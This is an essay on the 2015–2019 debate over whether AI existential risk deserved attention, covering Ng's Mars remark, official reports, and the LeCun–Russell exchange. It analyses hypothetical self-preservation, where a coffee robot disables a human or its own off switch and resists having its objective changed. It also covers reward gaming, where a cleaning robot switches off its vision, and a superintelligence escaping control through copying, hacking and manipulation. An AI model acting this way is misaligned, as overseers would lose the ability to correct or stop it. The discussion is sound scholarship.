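The earliest version of Ng's comparison that can still be found is in an interview with the news site Fusion, now hosted by its successor, Splinter, as *The case against killer robots*. The interview was published by 27 February 2015, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it. Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now colonists might be dying of pollution there, and people might ask how anyone could not care about them, but that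 it was "just not productive to work on that right now."

The phrase "killer robots" was in Fusion's headline, but Ng does not use it in the interview. By March it was in the abstract for his keynote at the GPU Technology Conference, run by the chip maker Nvidia. The abstract, which insideHPC's *Livestream GTC Keynote on Deep Learning at Baidu at 1100am PT* (2015) reproduces, promised to separate hype from reality about a technology that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes a 2015 version of Ng's Mars comparison, probably from this talk. In it Ng allows that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", then uses Mars to explain why he is not working today on stopping AI from turning evil.

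Ng made the comparison again in March 2016, this time mentioning only robots. At Structure Data, a conference in San Francisco, he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016) reports the remark in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, along with a milder one in which Ng did not object to a committee studying the danger, "but I don't want to be on it".

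The new wording made the worry sound sillier. "AI turning evil" described Bostrom's concern poorly, since a machine with a badly written objective isn't evil, but it did at least refer to how an AI might behave. "Killer robots" brings the *Terminator* films to mind. It was also a common name for autonomous weapons, which were a near-term prospect. Selman had just told the researchers in Puerto Rico that they might agree on a ban on these weapons.

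The verb also changed, which probably mattered more. In February Ng was explaining what he chose not to work on, but by 2016 the comparison was about worrying, which applies to everyone. A speech recognition specialist can sensibly decline to work on AI safety without thinking that everyone else should decline too.

Ng's own written version, a Quora answer titled *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, addresses existential risk more directly. He compares worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The answer is also harsher than the remark about committees, because he complains that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

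The comparison kept changing as it spread. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted Ng on "evil AI killer robots", which combines all the versions. In October of that year, Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, told an audience that Ng had likened work on preventing evil AI to "disrupting the space program" to prevent overpopulation on Mars. Ng had described such work only as unproductive in the Fusion interview, but in Etzioni's retelling it did damage.

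### What the comparison argues

Ng's joke rested on an argument. He saw no path from current software to a dangerous machine, so he inferred that such a machine was very far off, perhaps by centuries. He therefore saw no productive work to do on it now.

He had a good technical reason for the first step. He told Fusion that translation systems had processed practically all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it. The systems of 2015 therefore learned differently from the human brain, and much less efficiently.

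In an interview that September with Harris (2015), published as *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world just yet*, Ng extended the point by saying that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from many examples of an input paired with the right output (such as an email and the label "spam") to predict the output for new inputs. People learn in many other ways, mostly by looking around without anyone labelling things for them, and programs could barely do this. It was the best-informed argument any well-known sceptic made that year, and a useful corrective for anyone who had read about programs recognising cats and imagined something like a mind.

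It does not show how far away human-level AI was, though. When Fusion's reporter asked about the next forty years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", which does not give a timeline. He qualified his estimate of "hundreds of years" with "maybe thousands" and "I don't know". In the Quora answer he wrote that his group and others hoped for a breakthrough in the other forms of learning, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". That uncertainty also rules out being confident that a breakthrough is centuries away.

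Selman told the conference that many researchers had failed to see deep learning coming. If so, their failure to see a path in 2015 was weak evidence that no short path existed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell gave a more dramatic example in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell picked this example because it is striking, and experts have also correctly predicted that many things would not happen. The example shows that an expert's failure to see a path can be worthless as a forecast, but it does not show how often this happens.

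The last step of Ng's argument, that present work is useless because the danger is distant, was discussed on LessWrong in a thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). The title originally had "disses", until a commenter objected that Ng had only said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. The commenter thought this a fair description even for somebody who had looked into it. Another participant expected the interview to push AI risk slightly back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about". Both comments seem right, because what Ng said was narrower and more defensible than what most readers would remember.

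### Russell's reply

Russell answered that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He illustrated this with his asteroid example, and Muehlhauser had made the same point in December 2014, before Ng's interview appeared. Russell also objected to the choice of Mars. The joke works partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, but companies were spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

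The comparison with overpopulation is also misleading because overpopulation builds up over generations, and a census would reveal it long before the crisis. Alexander thought the real disagreement was about whether there would be similar warning of the danger from AI. If AI improves gradually, people can deal with the problem when they come to it, but if it improves very suddenly at some point, they need to have done the work already.

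Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, which is the kind of figure researchers gave in surveys, and that learning to control it will take 20 years. Waiting for a clear sign that AGI is on its way before starting that work succeeds only if the sign comes at least 20 years ahead. No future sign can come that early if AGI arrives within 20 years, and even if AGI arrives later, the sign may give less than 20 years' notice. The chance of being late is therefore more than 10%, and it is 100% if clear signs appear only ten years ahead.

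The same numbers also pose a small problem for Russell. If AGI arrives in 15 years, people who start today will not finish the 20 years of work in time either, though they will have done 15 years of it instead of very little. The case for starting early is stronger if AGI arrives later. If it arrives in 40 years with ten years' warning, starting now leaves ample time to finish, while waiting for the warning leaves only half the time needed. All this assumes that the work takes 20 years, and nobody knew how long it would take. If Ng could have ruled out AGI for a century, he could have accepted Russell's whole argument and still waited.

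A better argument for Ng's position is that early work on an unknown design may be wasted. Selman's history supports this. Someone who set out in 2000 to make AI safe might well have studied programs that reason with explicit rules, and much of that work would have been of little use once the field turned to neural networks. Such surprises make "no visible path" a poor forecast, but they also make it hard to know what to prepare for. Researchers doing this preparation would also not be working on other problems, such as the loss of jobs to automation, which Ng considered more serious and expected within years.

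How much would be wasted depends on the kind of work. Methods for inspecting one kind of program may be useless for the next, but the difficulty of writing down what people want arises with any design. Wiener described it in 1960, when computers had almost nothing in common with Baidu's. A few people could study it for a few decades at very little cost, and most of the well-known sceptics did not object to that when asked directly.

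## 2016 to 2019: the arguments given for dismissing the risk

Andrew Ng compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars in interviews and talks, where speakers aren't expected to cite sources. In the autumn of 2016, two committees, one based at Stanford and the other at the White House, expressed similar opinions in long official reports, with room to explain their reasons.

### Two official reports

The Stanford project, AI100, grew out of the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned that panel, sat on the standing committee that gave AI100 the task of describing how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The seventeen members of the study panel included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who had both publicly dismissed the risk, and Milind Tambe, who had led the AAAI group on disruptive advances.

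The AI100 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), because nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon. The panel also expected progress to be gradual, without sudden jumps in technique. These claims mostly concerned the years up to 2030, the period the panel had studied.

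The panel set no such limit in the sentence Stuart Russell objected to, which called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible. The sentence comes in the overview, just after a complaint about films and novels, and has no supporting reference. At least one panel member, Brooks, did not believe it in the sense Russell gave it. He wrote on his website that human-level AI was "of course" possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise, though he suspected people might not be clever enough to build it. He still put his name to the report, which supports the milder reading of the sentence as a jibe at Hollywood.

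The panel also warned that public fear could slow AI development or drive it underground, which would hold up work on making AI safe. That may be true, but it is a reason to reassure the public whether or not the danger is real.

In October 2016, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that near- to medium-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it said, the government should address present risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This argument is clever because it spares officials from deciding who is right. But the investment in long-term research makes most sense if the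 fears might be justified, which is presumably why MIRI, an advocate of such research, called the result "very promising".

The officials' evidence on timing was weaker. Their covering letter called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, and the main text reported a consensus that this was at least decades away. Yet a footnote to that sentence gave the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only fourteen years off. The footnote also mentioned that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Simon's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but experts had recently erred in the other direction, and the officials themselves wrote that progress since about 2010 had surprised specialists. On a widely used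 test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

Researchers' professional societies had encouraged the officials to be sceptical. The White House had asked for comments and received 161, some of which MIRI excerpted. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book", and noted that the prominent people repeating the idea came from "non-AI disciplines". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, complained about "celebrity non-experts". Both groups pointed out that current systems worked only on narrow problems, which is weak evidence about later ones. But AAAI also called research on safer AI urgent and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It thought losing control of an AI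 system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine.

Etzioni, who polled AAAI's fellows about superintelligence in 2016, opened the White House's public workshops on AI that year. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that there would be ample time to address concerns about AGI later. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, saying that if general AI was on its way, people's children or grandchildren would see it coming and "figure it out". Neither explained why people would see it coming early enough to respond.

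A day after the White House report came out, Mlot (2016), in *White House*, gave the public a simpler version of its message, under a headline that included the words "don't worry about killer robots". Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, complained that the officials had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm anybody.

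### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and an outsider to the field, argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence consists of separate abilities with no common scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a person. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

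He argued more convincingly that because every engineering design involves trade-offs, a machine that did everything would do nothing very well. He noted that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine could beat an average person at every physical task. He also argued that thinking is only part of science, since even a very clever machine could not learn how cells age without experiments, which take time.

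Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied to Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one person can be better than another at a job even if no single scale measures the skills involved. A centre fielder in baseball needs several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them. Kelly could answer that trade-offs will prevent any machine from surpassing people in every ability, but Russell pointed out that a machine doesn't need to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet they survive only because people allow it. A machine would need to surpass people only in the abilities that determine who gets their way, such as planning and persuasion.

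Felten had co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the White House report. In his reply to Kelly, he called it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass people's, "and quite possibly within our lifetimes". This view is compatible with the report, but few readers would have guessed it from the headlines.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a version of Kelly's argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He called intelligence a "contraption of gadgets" and the idea of AGI barely coherent, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had a project to build one. DeepMind had been working on one openly since 2010. Later events have also weakened the general argument, since a single large language model can now translate, write software and explain laboratory biology, often very well. Kelly's point about having to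 wait for experiments has held up better, though it suggests only that a powerful machine would make some discoveries slowly.

### The coffee robot

Pinker and Yann LeCun had a stronger argument about motives. They said that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. In their view, people often want to dominate each other because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. They argued that machines, which engineers design, will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do", and gave the example of female orangutans, which are highly intelligent but do not seek dominance.

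Bostrom agreed with their premise. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He disputed their conclusion because of a second idea, instrumental convergence, which generalises Russell's point about the off switch. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's goal unchanged are useful for almost any goal.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and a debate about instrumental convergence followed in the comments. Russell offered a toy example in which a robot's only reward is 1 point for fetching coffee. There is a probability *p* that a human will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot can expect 1 − *p* points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button first. It should therefore press the button whenever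 *p* is above zero, even if it feels no hatred or love of power.

Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, if pressing the button carries a probability *q* that somebody stops the robot, the robot should press it only when *q* is smaller than *p*, which Zador thought would almost never happen. He added that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant to show that the robot need not kill anyone, but Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

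LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world". He argued that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Its builders would put safeguards into its objective, as carmakers fit brakes, and would add more when they noticed problems. He also said that machines are easy to attack physically, and that a specialised machine built to stop a dangerous one would win if both had similar computing power.

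LeCun was right that a safeguard would work in the toy example. If the designers subtract more than *p* points for pressing the button, the robot will leave it alone. But the robot might also lock the door or disable its own switch, and each of those actions would need its own penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one.

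LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after bad side effects emerged, and he considered this an ordinary correction. Russell took the same episode as proof that clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a kind of moderator, thought the dispute was mainly about whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. Bengio said that dangerous machines were not imminent and that much of the discussion was far from the *Terminator* scenarios in the media. But he worried that as systems became more powerful, people would have less time to correct their mistakes. He also liked Russell's proposal for a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore avoids actions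 that might hurt them.

Zador conceded that aligning machines with human values was important and unsolved. LeCun conceded that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change objectives when bad effects appear. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objective could not be changed. Russell conceded less, but he presented his result as a fact about the example "as I defined it", and he never properly answered LeCun's point about defensive machines.

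LeCun's remaining disagreement was the original one. If someone changes the robot's objective from fetching coffee to washing dishes, the coffee probably won't arrive, so the robot has the same reason to resist the change as it has to resist being switched off. LeCun answered that engineers could directly modify a machine's objective, but this assumes that the machine would let them.

Later in the debate he made a better point, that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and afterwards it did its job "with no regards to the objective", so it could not plan to protect that objective. Programs that invented their own strategies did so in games and simple simulations. He said they were arguing about the sex of angels until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

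This was probably the most serious objection to the 2010s case for AI risk. That case relied on idealised agents that plan how to maximise a fixed objective, and a network that labels photographs does not do this. Russell's reply was about where the field was going, rather than its current state, which LeCun was talking about. He said that nearly all AI research still followed the plan of optimising a fixed objective, and that he could see that a future machine's success would be a problem without knowing how it would succeed.

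Much of LeCun's objection no longer applies because the technology has changed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that developers have since given their models access to the internet, and companies now sell models that carry out long tasks on their own. This does not prove Russell's conclusion, because these agents are still not the perfect maximisers of his example.

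### Would a clever machine misunderstand?

Brooks had a different reason for doubting that a machine would cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal people had given it. In a passage that Russell quotes, Brooks argued that any program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Pinker developed the idea using a scenario from advocates of AI safety, in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine that literal-minded would be too stupid to be dangerous.

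Russell replied that the machine might know perfectly well that people object to the flood, but unless its objective includes their objections, they are "none of its concern". Similarly, becoming a better driver does not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

This reply is especially awkward for Pinker, who had argued in the same article that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and common sense, questioned that separation. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), she answered Russell that the discussion suffered from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail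 to care about human values. If this were true, it would answer Russell, but a sceptic who adopts it must give up the claim that intelligence brings no goals with it, and therefore also LeCun's and Pinker's argument about drives, which relies on that claim.

Language models have made part of Brooks's argument more plausible. They usually understand what a user means, including things the user did not spell out, so a disaster caused by a machine taking instructions too literally now seems less likely than it did in 2014. But this does not address Russell's reply, which was about what a machine would do with that understanding.

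### Switching it off, and fixing it later

Russell thought the most common response among AI researchers was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, gave a popular version of this argument in 2016, asking whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and start "turning these computers off". (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.) Pinker thought "Don't build one" was an even simpler way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer.

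Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into what they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to shut it down. People could refuse at each stage. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere, break into computer systems or manipulate the people in charge. They infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the first dangerous machine might be much weaker than that, and that people might catch it.

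They consider the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine, more promising. But it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and everyone agrees not to build it. They point out that recent models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, which also counts against AI100's expectation of progress without surprises. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, and no laboratory joined.

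Pinker argued more broadly that engineers would deal with safety as they always had, by developing technology incrementally, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because that is what building bridges means. LeCun made a similar argument in the Facebook debate, saying that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that people fixed both problems.

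Russell answered that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could go wrong, which was what Pinker wanted them to stop doing about AI. He also noted that advanced societies with such cultures had still produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. These accidents support his argument less than he suggests, since people survived them and learned from them, as Pinker would expect. The more important question is whether anybody would be left able to fix a superhuman machine after its first serious failure. This was Bengio's worry about powerful systems, and neither Pinker nor LeCun gave much reason to expect that society could recover from AI failures as it does from jetliner failures.

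### Distraction from present harms

LeCun and Zador also wrote that fear of a robot takeover distracts people from more likely dangers, such as AI weapons and unemployment. Critics concerned with fairness and ethics later emphasized this argument more, most prominently in 2023. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

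The fuller argument is that predictions of doom attract investment by making AI look powerful. It also holds that they let technology executives dominate the debate and steer it towards the future, which makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility for what their products do now. The argument is about what people should spend their time on, so someone can accept it and still believe that the risk is real.

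Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They think ChatGPT explains the surge in investment better than such talk does. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by web searches and funding, had grown or held steady. This evidence is fairly thin, since it can't show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

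### Russell's charge of tribalism

Russell suspected that the AI100 panel's remark about superhuman robots came mainly from tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against what researchers saw as attacks on AI. He found it odd that they would defend AI by predicting that the field would never achieve its goals. He had also collected very poor arguments from articles and conferences. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity.

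Bad arguments show that people were not thinking carefully, but they don't show why. Irritation with real mistakes is another possible motive. Brooks wrote in 2017 that he and Etzioni had to spend time "pushing back" on false predictions, such as forecasts that robots would soon take almost all of certain jobs, although nobody had realistically demonstrated a robot doing them. Tribalism is also a poor explanation for why AAAI told the White House that safety research was urgent. Russell overstated his case when he wrote that the sceptics had "not even tried" to explain why superintelligence would never arrive. Kelly had tried at length, and Russell answered him in the same article.

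A sceptic could also reply that Russell had chosen easy targets. LeCun, Brooks and Kelly showed signs of having thought independently. LeCun based his point about autonomy on his knowledge of how the systems of 2019 worked, and Brooks drew on decades of building robots. Kelly's theory of intelligence had serious problems, but he had plainly worked it out himself.

Other arguments sound formulaic. Pinker mocked the idea that people could be clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but "so moronic" as to put it in charge of everything without testing it. A year later, LeCun mocked the idea that people could be smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to keep "giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards". The two jokes have the same structure and even use the same adjective. LeCun may have come up with his independently, but the resemblance matters because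 Pinker had assured his readers that most AI experts were not losing sleep over the risk. A reader who took the two men for separate authorities might have been counting one argument twice.

Sceptics also described the danger as a race of machines. AI100's panel wrote of a "race of superhuman robots" and Ng of "a race of killer robots". Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, wrote of a "dominant race of machines" in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. Bostrom's argument requires only one machine with a badly chosen goal, so all three were rejecting a claim he had not made.

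Few sceptics wrote their arguments out in full. Swoboda and colleagues found plenty of arguments in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, but hardly any in scholarly work, and had to reconstruct the premises themselves. Yampolskiy had catalogued objections of every type, but they selected the three arguments they considered most popular, which were distraction, checkpoints and human frailty. The human frailty argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so reducing those failings is enough. They reply that this is true but useless if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, and that finding out which failings matter may require studying the catastrophes. None of the three arguments depends on superintelligence being impossible or centuries away, whereas the best-known dismissals of the 2010s did.

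## The stigma of association with rationalists and effective altruists

Sceptics and most of the people they were answering seldom wrote out their arguments in scholarly form. By the 2000s, the few people working full-time on the control of superintelligence published mainly on mailing lists, blogs and their own websites. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no degree, who in 2000 founded the nonprofit that became MIRI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to his work. Many of the field's prominent researchers say they were drawn in by his essays and his very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

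His early readers came largely from economics blogs and from the mailing lists of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. Outsiders often found these interests strange, and some found them sinister. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains "eugenicist thought experiments", referring to passages about selecting for particular traits in human reproduction.

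MIRI published little that a machine learning researcher would have come across. Some of its work was technically strong, including a 2013 paper on probabilistic logic that a logic professor later called groundbreaking, but it was far from what most people at NeurIPS worked on. Around the same time, MIRI's stated plan was to build a safe, self-improving AI itself, with a small team. That must have sounded grandiose or naive coming from an organisation with almost no record in machine learning.

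In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made "Roko's basilisk" famous. For years, the press retold it as a story about people who had frightened themselves with a thought experiment.

The community also had wealthy supporters. Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders at an event Thiel hosted with MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early supporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, later paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. This support sustained the work when universities had no interest in it, but it also made the subject look like a hobby for billionaires.

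### How the association worked

In stigma by association, a listener takes a mention of superintelligence as a sign that the speaker belongs to a certain group. The listener then judges the speaker, and often the argument, by that group's reputation.

It can be quite reasonable to guess that a researcher who brings up superintelligence is a rationalist. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 researchers are rationalists, and that in a given year 18 of them and 20 of the other 980 researchers mention the subject to a colleague. The guess would be right in 18 cases out of 38, or nearly half the time, although rationalists are only 2% of the researchers. If most of the others then notice their colleagues' disapproval and drop the subject, so that only 5 still mention it while the same 18 rationalists continue, the guess would be right in 18 cases out of 23, or 78% of the time. The stigma would have made the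 topic a better sign of membership without changing how good the argument is.

The second step is harder to defend, but it isn't always a mistake. Someone who can't assess an argument directly has to rely partly on who believes it, as Holden Karnofsky did for years. He recalled that a wide range of people he spoke to had found MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly". Machine learning professors had less excuse, because they could have assessed at least part of the argument themselves.

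### Testimony from both sides

In June 2022, an engineer who had begun their career in a large technology company's AI lab told a rationalist audience how colleagues there reacted when someone raised AGI safety, even over lunch. They found the topic distracting, and also rude because it implied that work they all cared about might be harmful. Raising it also lowered the speaker's status. The engineer illustrated this with an imagined colleague who asks, "Wait, are you one of those LessWrong people?" and then assumes that the speaker is "anti-woke" and sides with James Damore, whom Google had fired in 2017 over a memo about women in technology.

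The engineer was dramatising an attitude, so this is weaker evidence than a remembered conversation. But it shows how much a listener might infer about a speaker from one topic, including their views on questions unrelated to AI.

Other accounts from the stigmatised side are similar. A researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked on alignment recalled that most of the researchers he met there thought the company's mission of building AGI was eccentric. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) quotes a complaint that "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person", and that this would affect your job prospects. These people describe embarrassment and fear, but none names a colleague who lost a post or a grant. They also had a motive to blame social pressure, because it is a more comfortable explanation for failing to persuade people than a weak argument.

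Testimony from outside the community is therefore more valuable, and some of the best comes from Vincent Conitzer, then a professor of computer science at Duke University. He wasn't entirely detached, since he held a grant that Musk had funded through the Future of Life Institute, but he was a mainstream AI researcher and did not endorse Bostrom's conclusions. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) described that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix, where Bostrom was the most controversial speaker in recent memory. After the talk, Conitzer saw some researchers complain on social media that the forum gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as he saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most people had shrugged and gone back to work.

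In a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs when he said the talk had been blissfully free of data, though he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Conitzer attributed the mood to the field's long fight for respectability after the AI winters, which made researchers want to avoid "at all costs" anything that looked like hype or seemed to lie outside science. This explanation implies that they would have been wary of Bostrom regardless of any association with LessWrong.

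David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI safety, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment, and the people worried about existential risk more broadly, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, also spoke to Transformer and compared the suspicion of this community to the suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

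### The "Donald Trump" of AI

Later in 2016 Etzioni published his poll of AAAI fellows in *MIT Technology Review*, with some of their comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces one from an anonymous fellow, who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and said his institute existed to find threats to humanity. The fellow added, "I am tempted to refer to him as the 'Donald Trump' of AI."

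The first part of this is an argument that an institute that studies existential threats will tend to find them, so a careful reader should discount its warnings somewhat. The comparison with Trump, made during that year's presidential campaign, expresses only contempt.

Allan Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally under the pretext of disputing his survey results. On 2 November Etzioni replied that he should not have quoted the remark and had not meant to endorse it. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted the apology. So there were limits to how openly a prominent researcher could insult someone who worried about AI risk, though Etzioni seems to have discovered them only after publication. The fellow who made the remark never had to defend it.

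### Learning to sound normal

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google, with co-authors that included researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective did not include avoiding damage to vases. If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.

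The robot that switches off its vision has the same fault as the suffering-minimising machine in Russell and Norvig's textbook, but a graduate student could study the robot without mentioning extinction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged the public debate about superintelligence but argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to make discussion speculative and imprecise.

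This was partly a matter of tact, but it also improved the research. Dietterich had asked what experiments anyone could run, and the paper suggested several. It proposed five problems that people could work on with existing systems, including how to supervise a machine when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, and how to let it explore without doing damage. The disadvantage was that a reader could accept all five and still think worries about superintelligence were silly.

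Funders also looked for respectable recipients. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and about ten times as much to a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, who worked on these grants, explained that year that MIRI's type of research had "not gained much support among AI researchers", so it would do little to attract new people to the field. This reasoning was sensible if the aim was to recruit from mainstream machine learning. Critics within the rationalist community objected that Open Philanthropy was deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the problem seriously.

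Russell was an ideal spokesman because he had co-written the standard textbook, so nobody could call him an outsider. His 2019 book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, also made the subject sound much less strange. Bostrom had discussed possibilities such as an AI that freezes everybody because freezing does not technically count as killing. Russell began with social media, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and explained much of his own research through a robot, Robbie, that runs errands for a woman named Harriet. He covered the stranger scenarios only briefly. One admirer of both Bostrom's book and Russell's could imagine his mother reading Russell's and nodding along.

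Russell may not have been trying to disguise anything. A reader who had talked to him thought the book simply reflected how he had come to be worried, which owed little to traditional futurism. Still, the admiring reviewer was uneasy about playing up AI's nearer-term dangers for rhetorical benefit. He wondered whether people concerned about superintelligence would be believed when it mattered if they joined every panic about AI.

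### Reasons for caution

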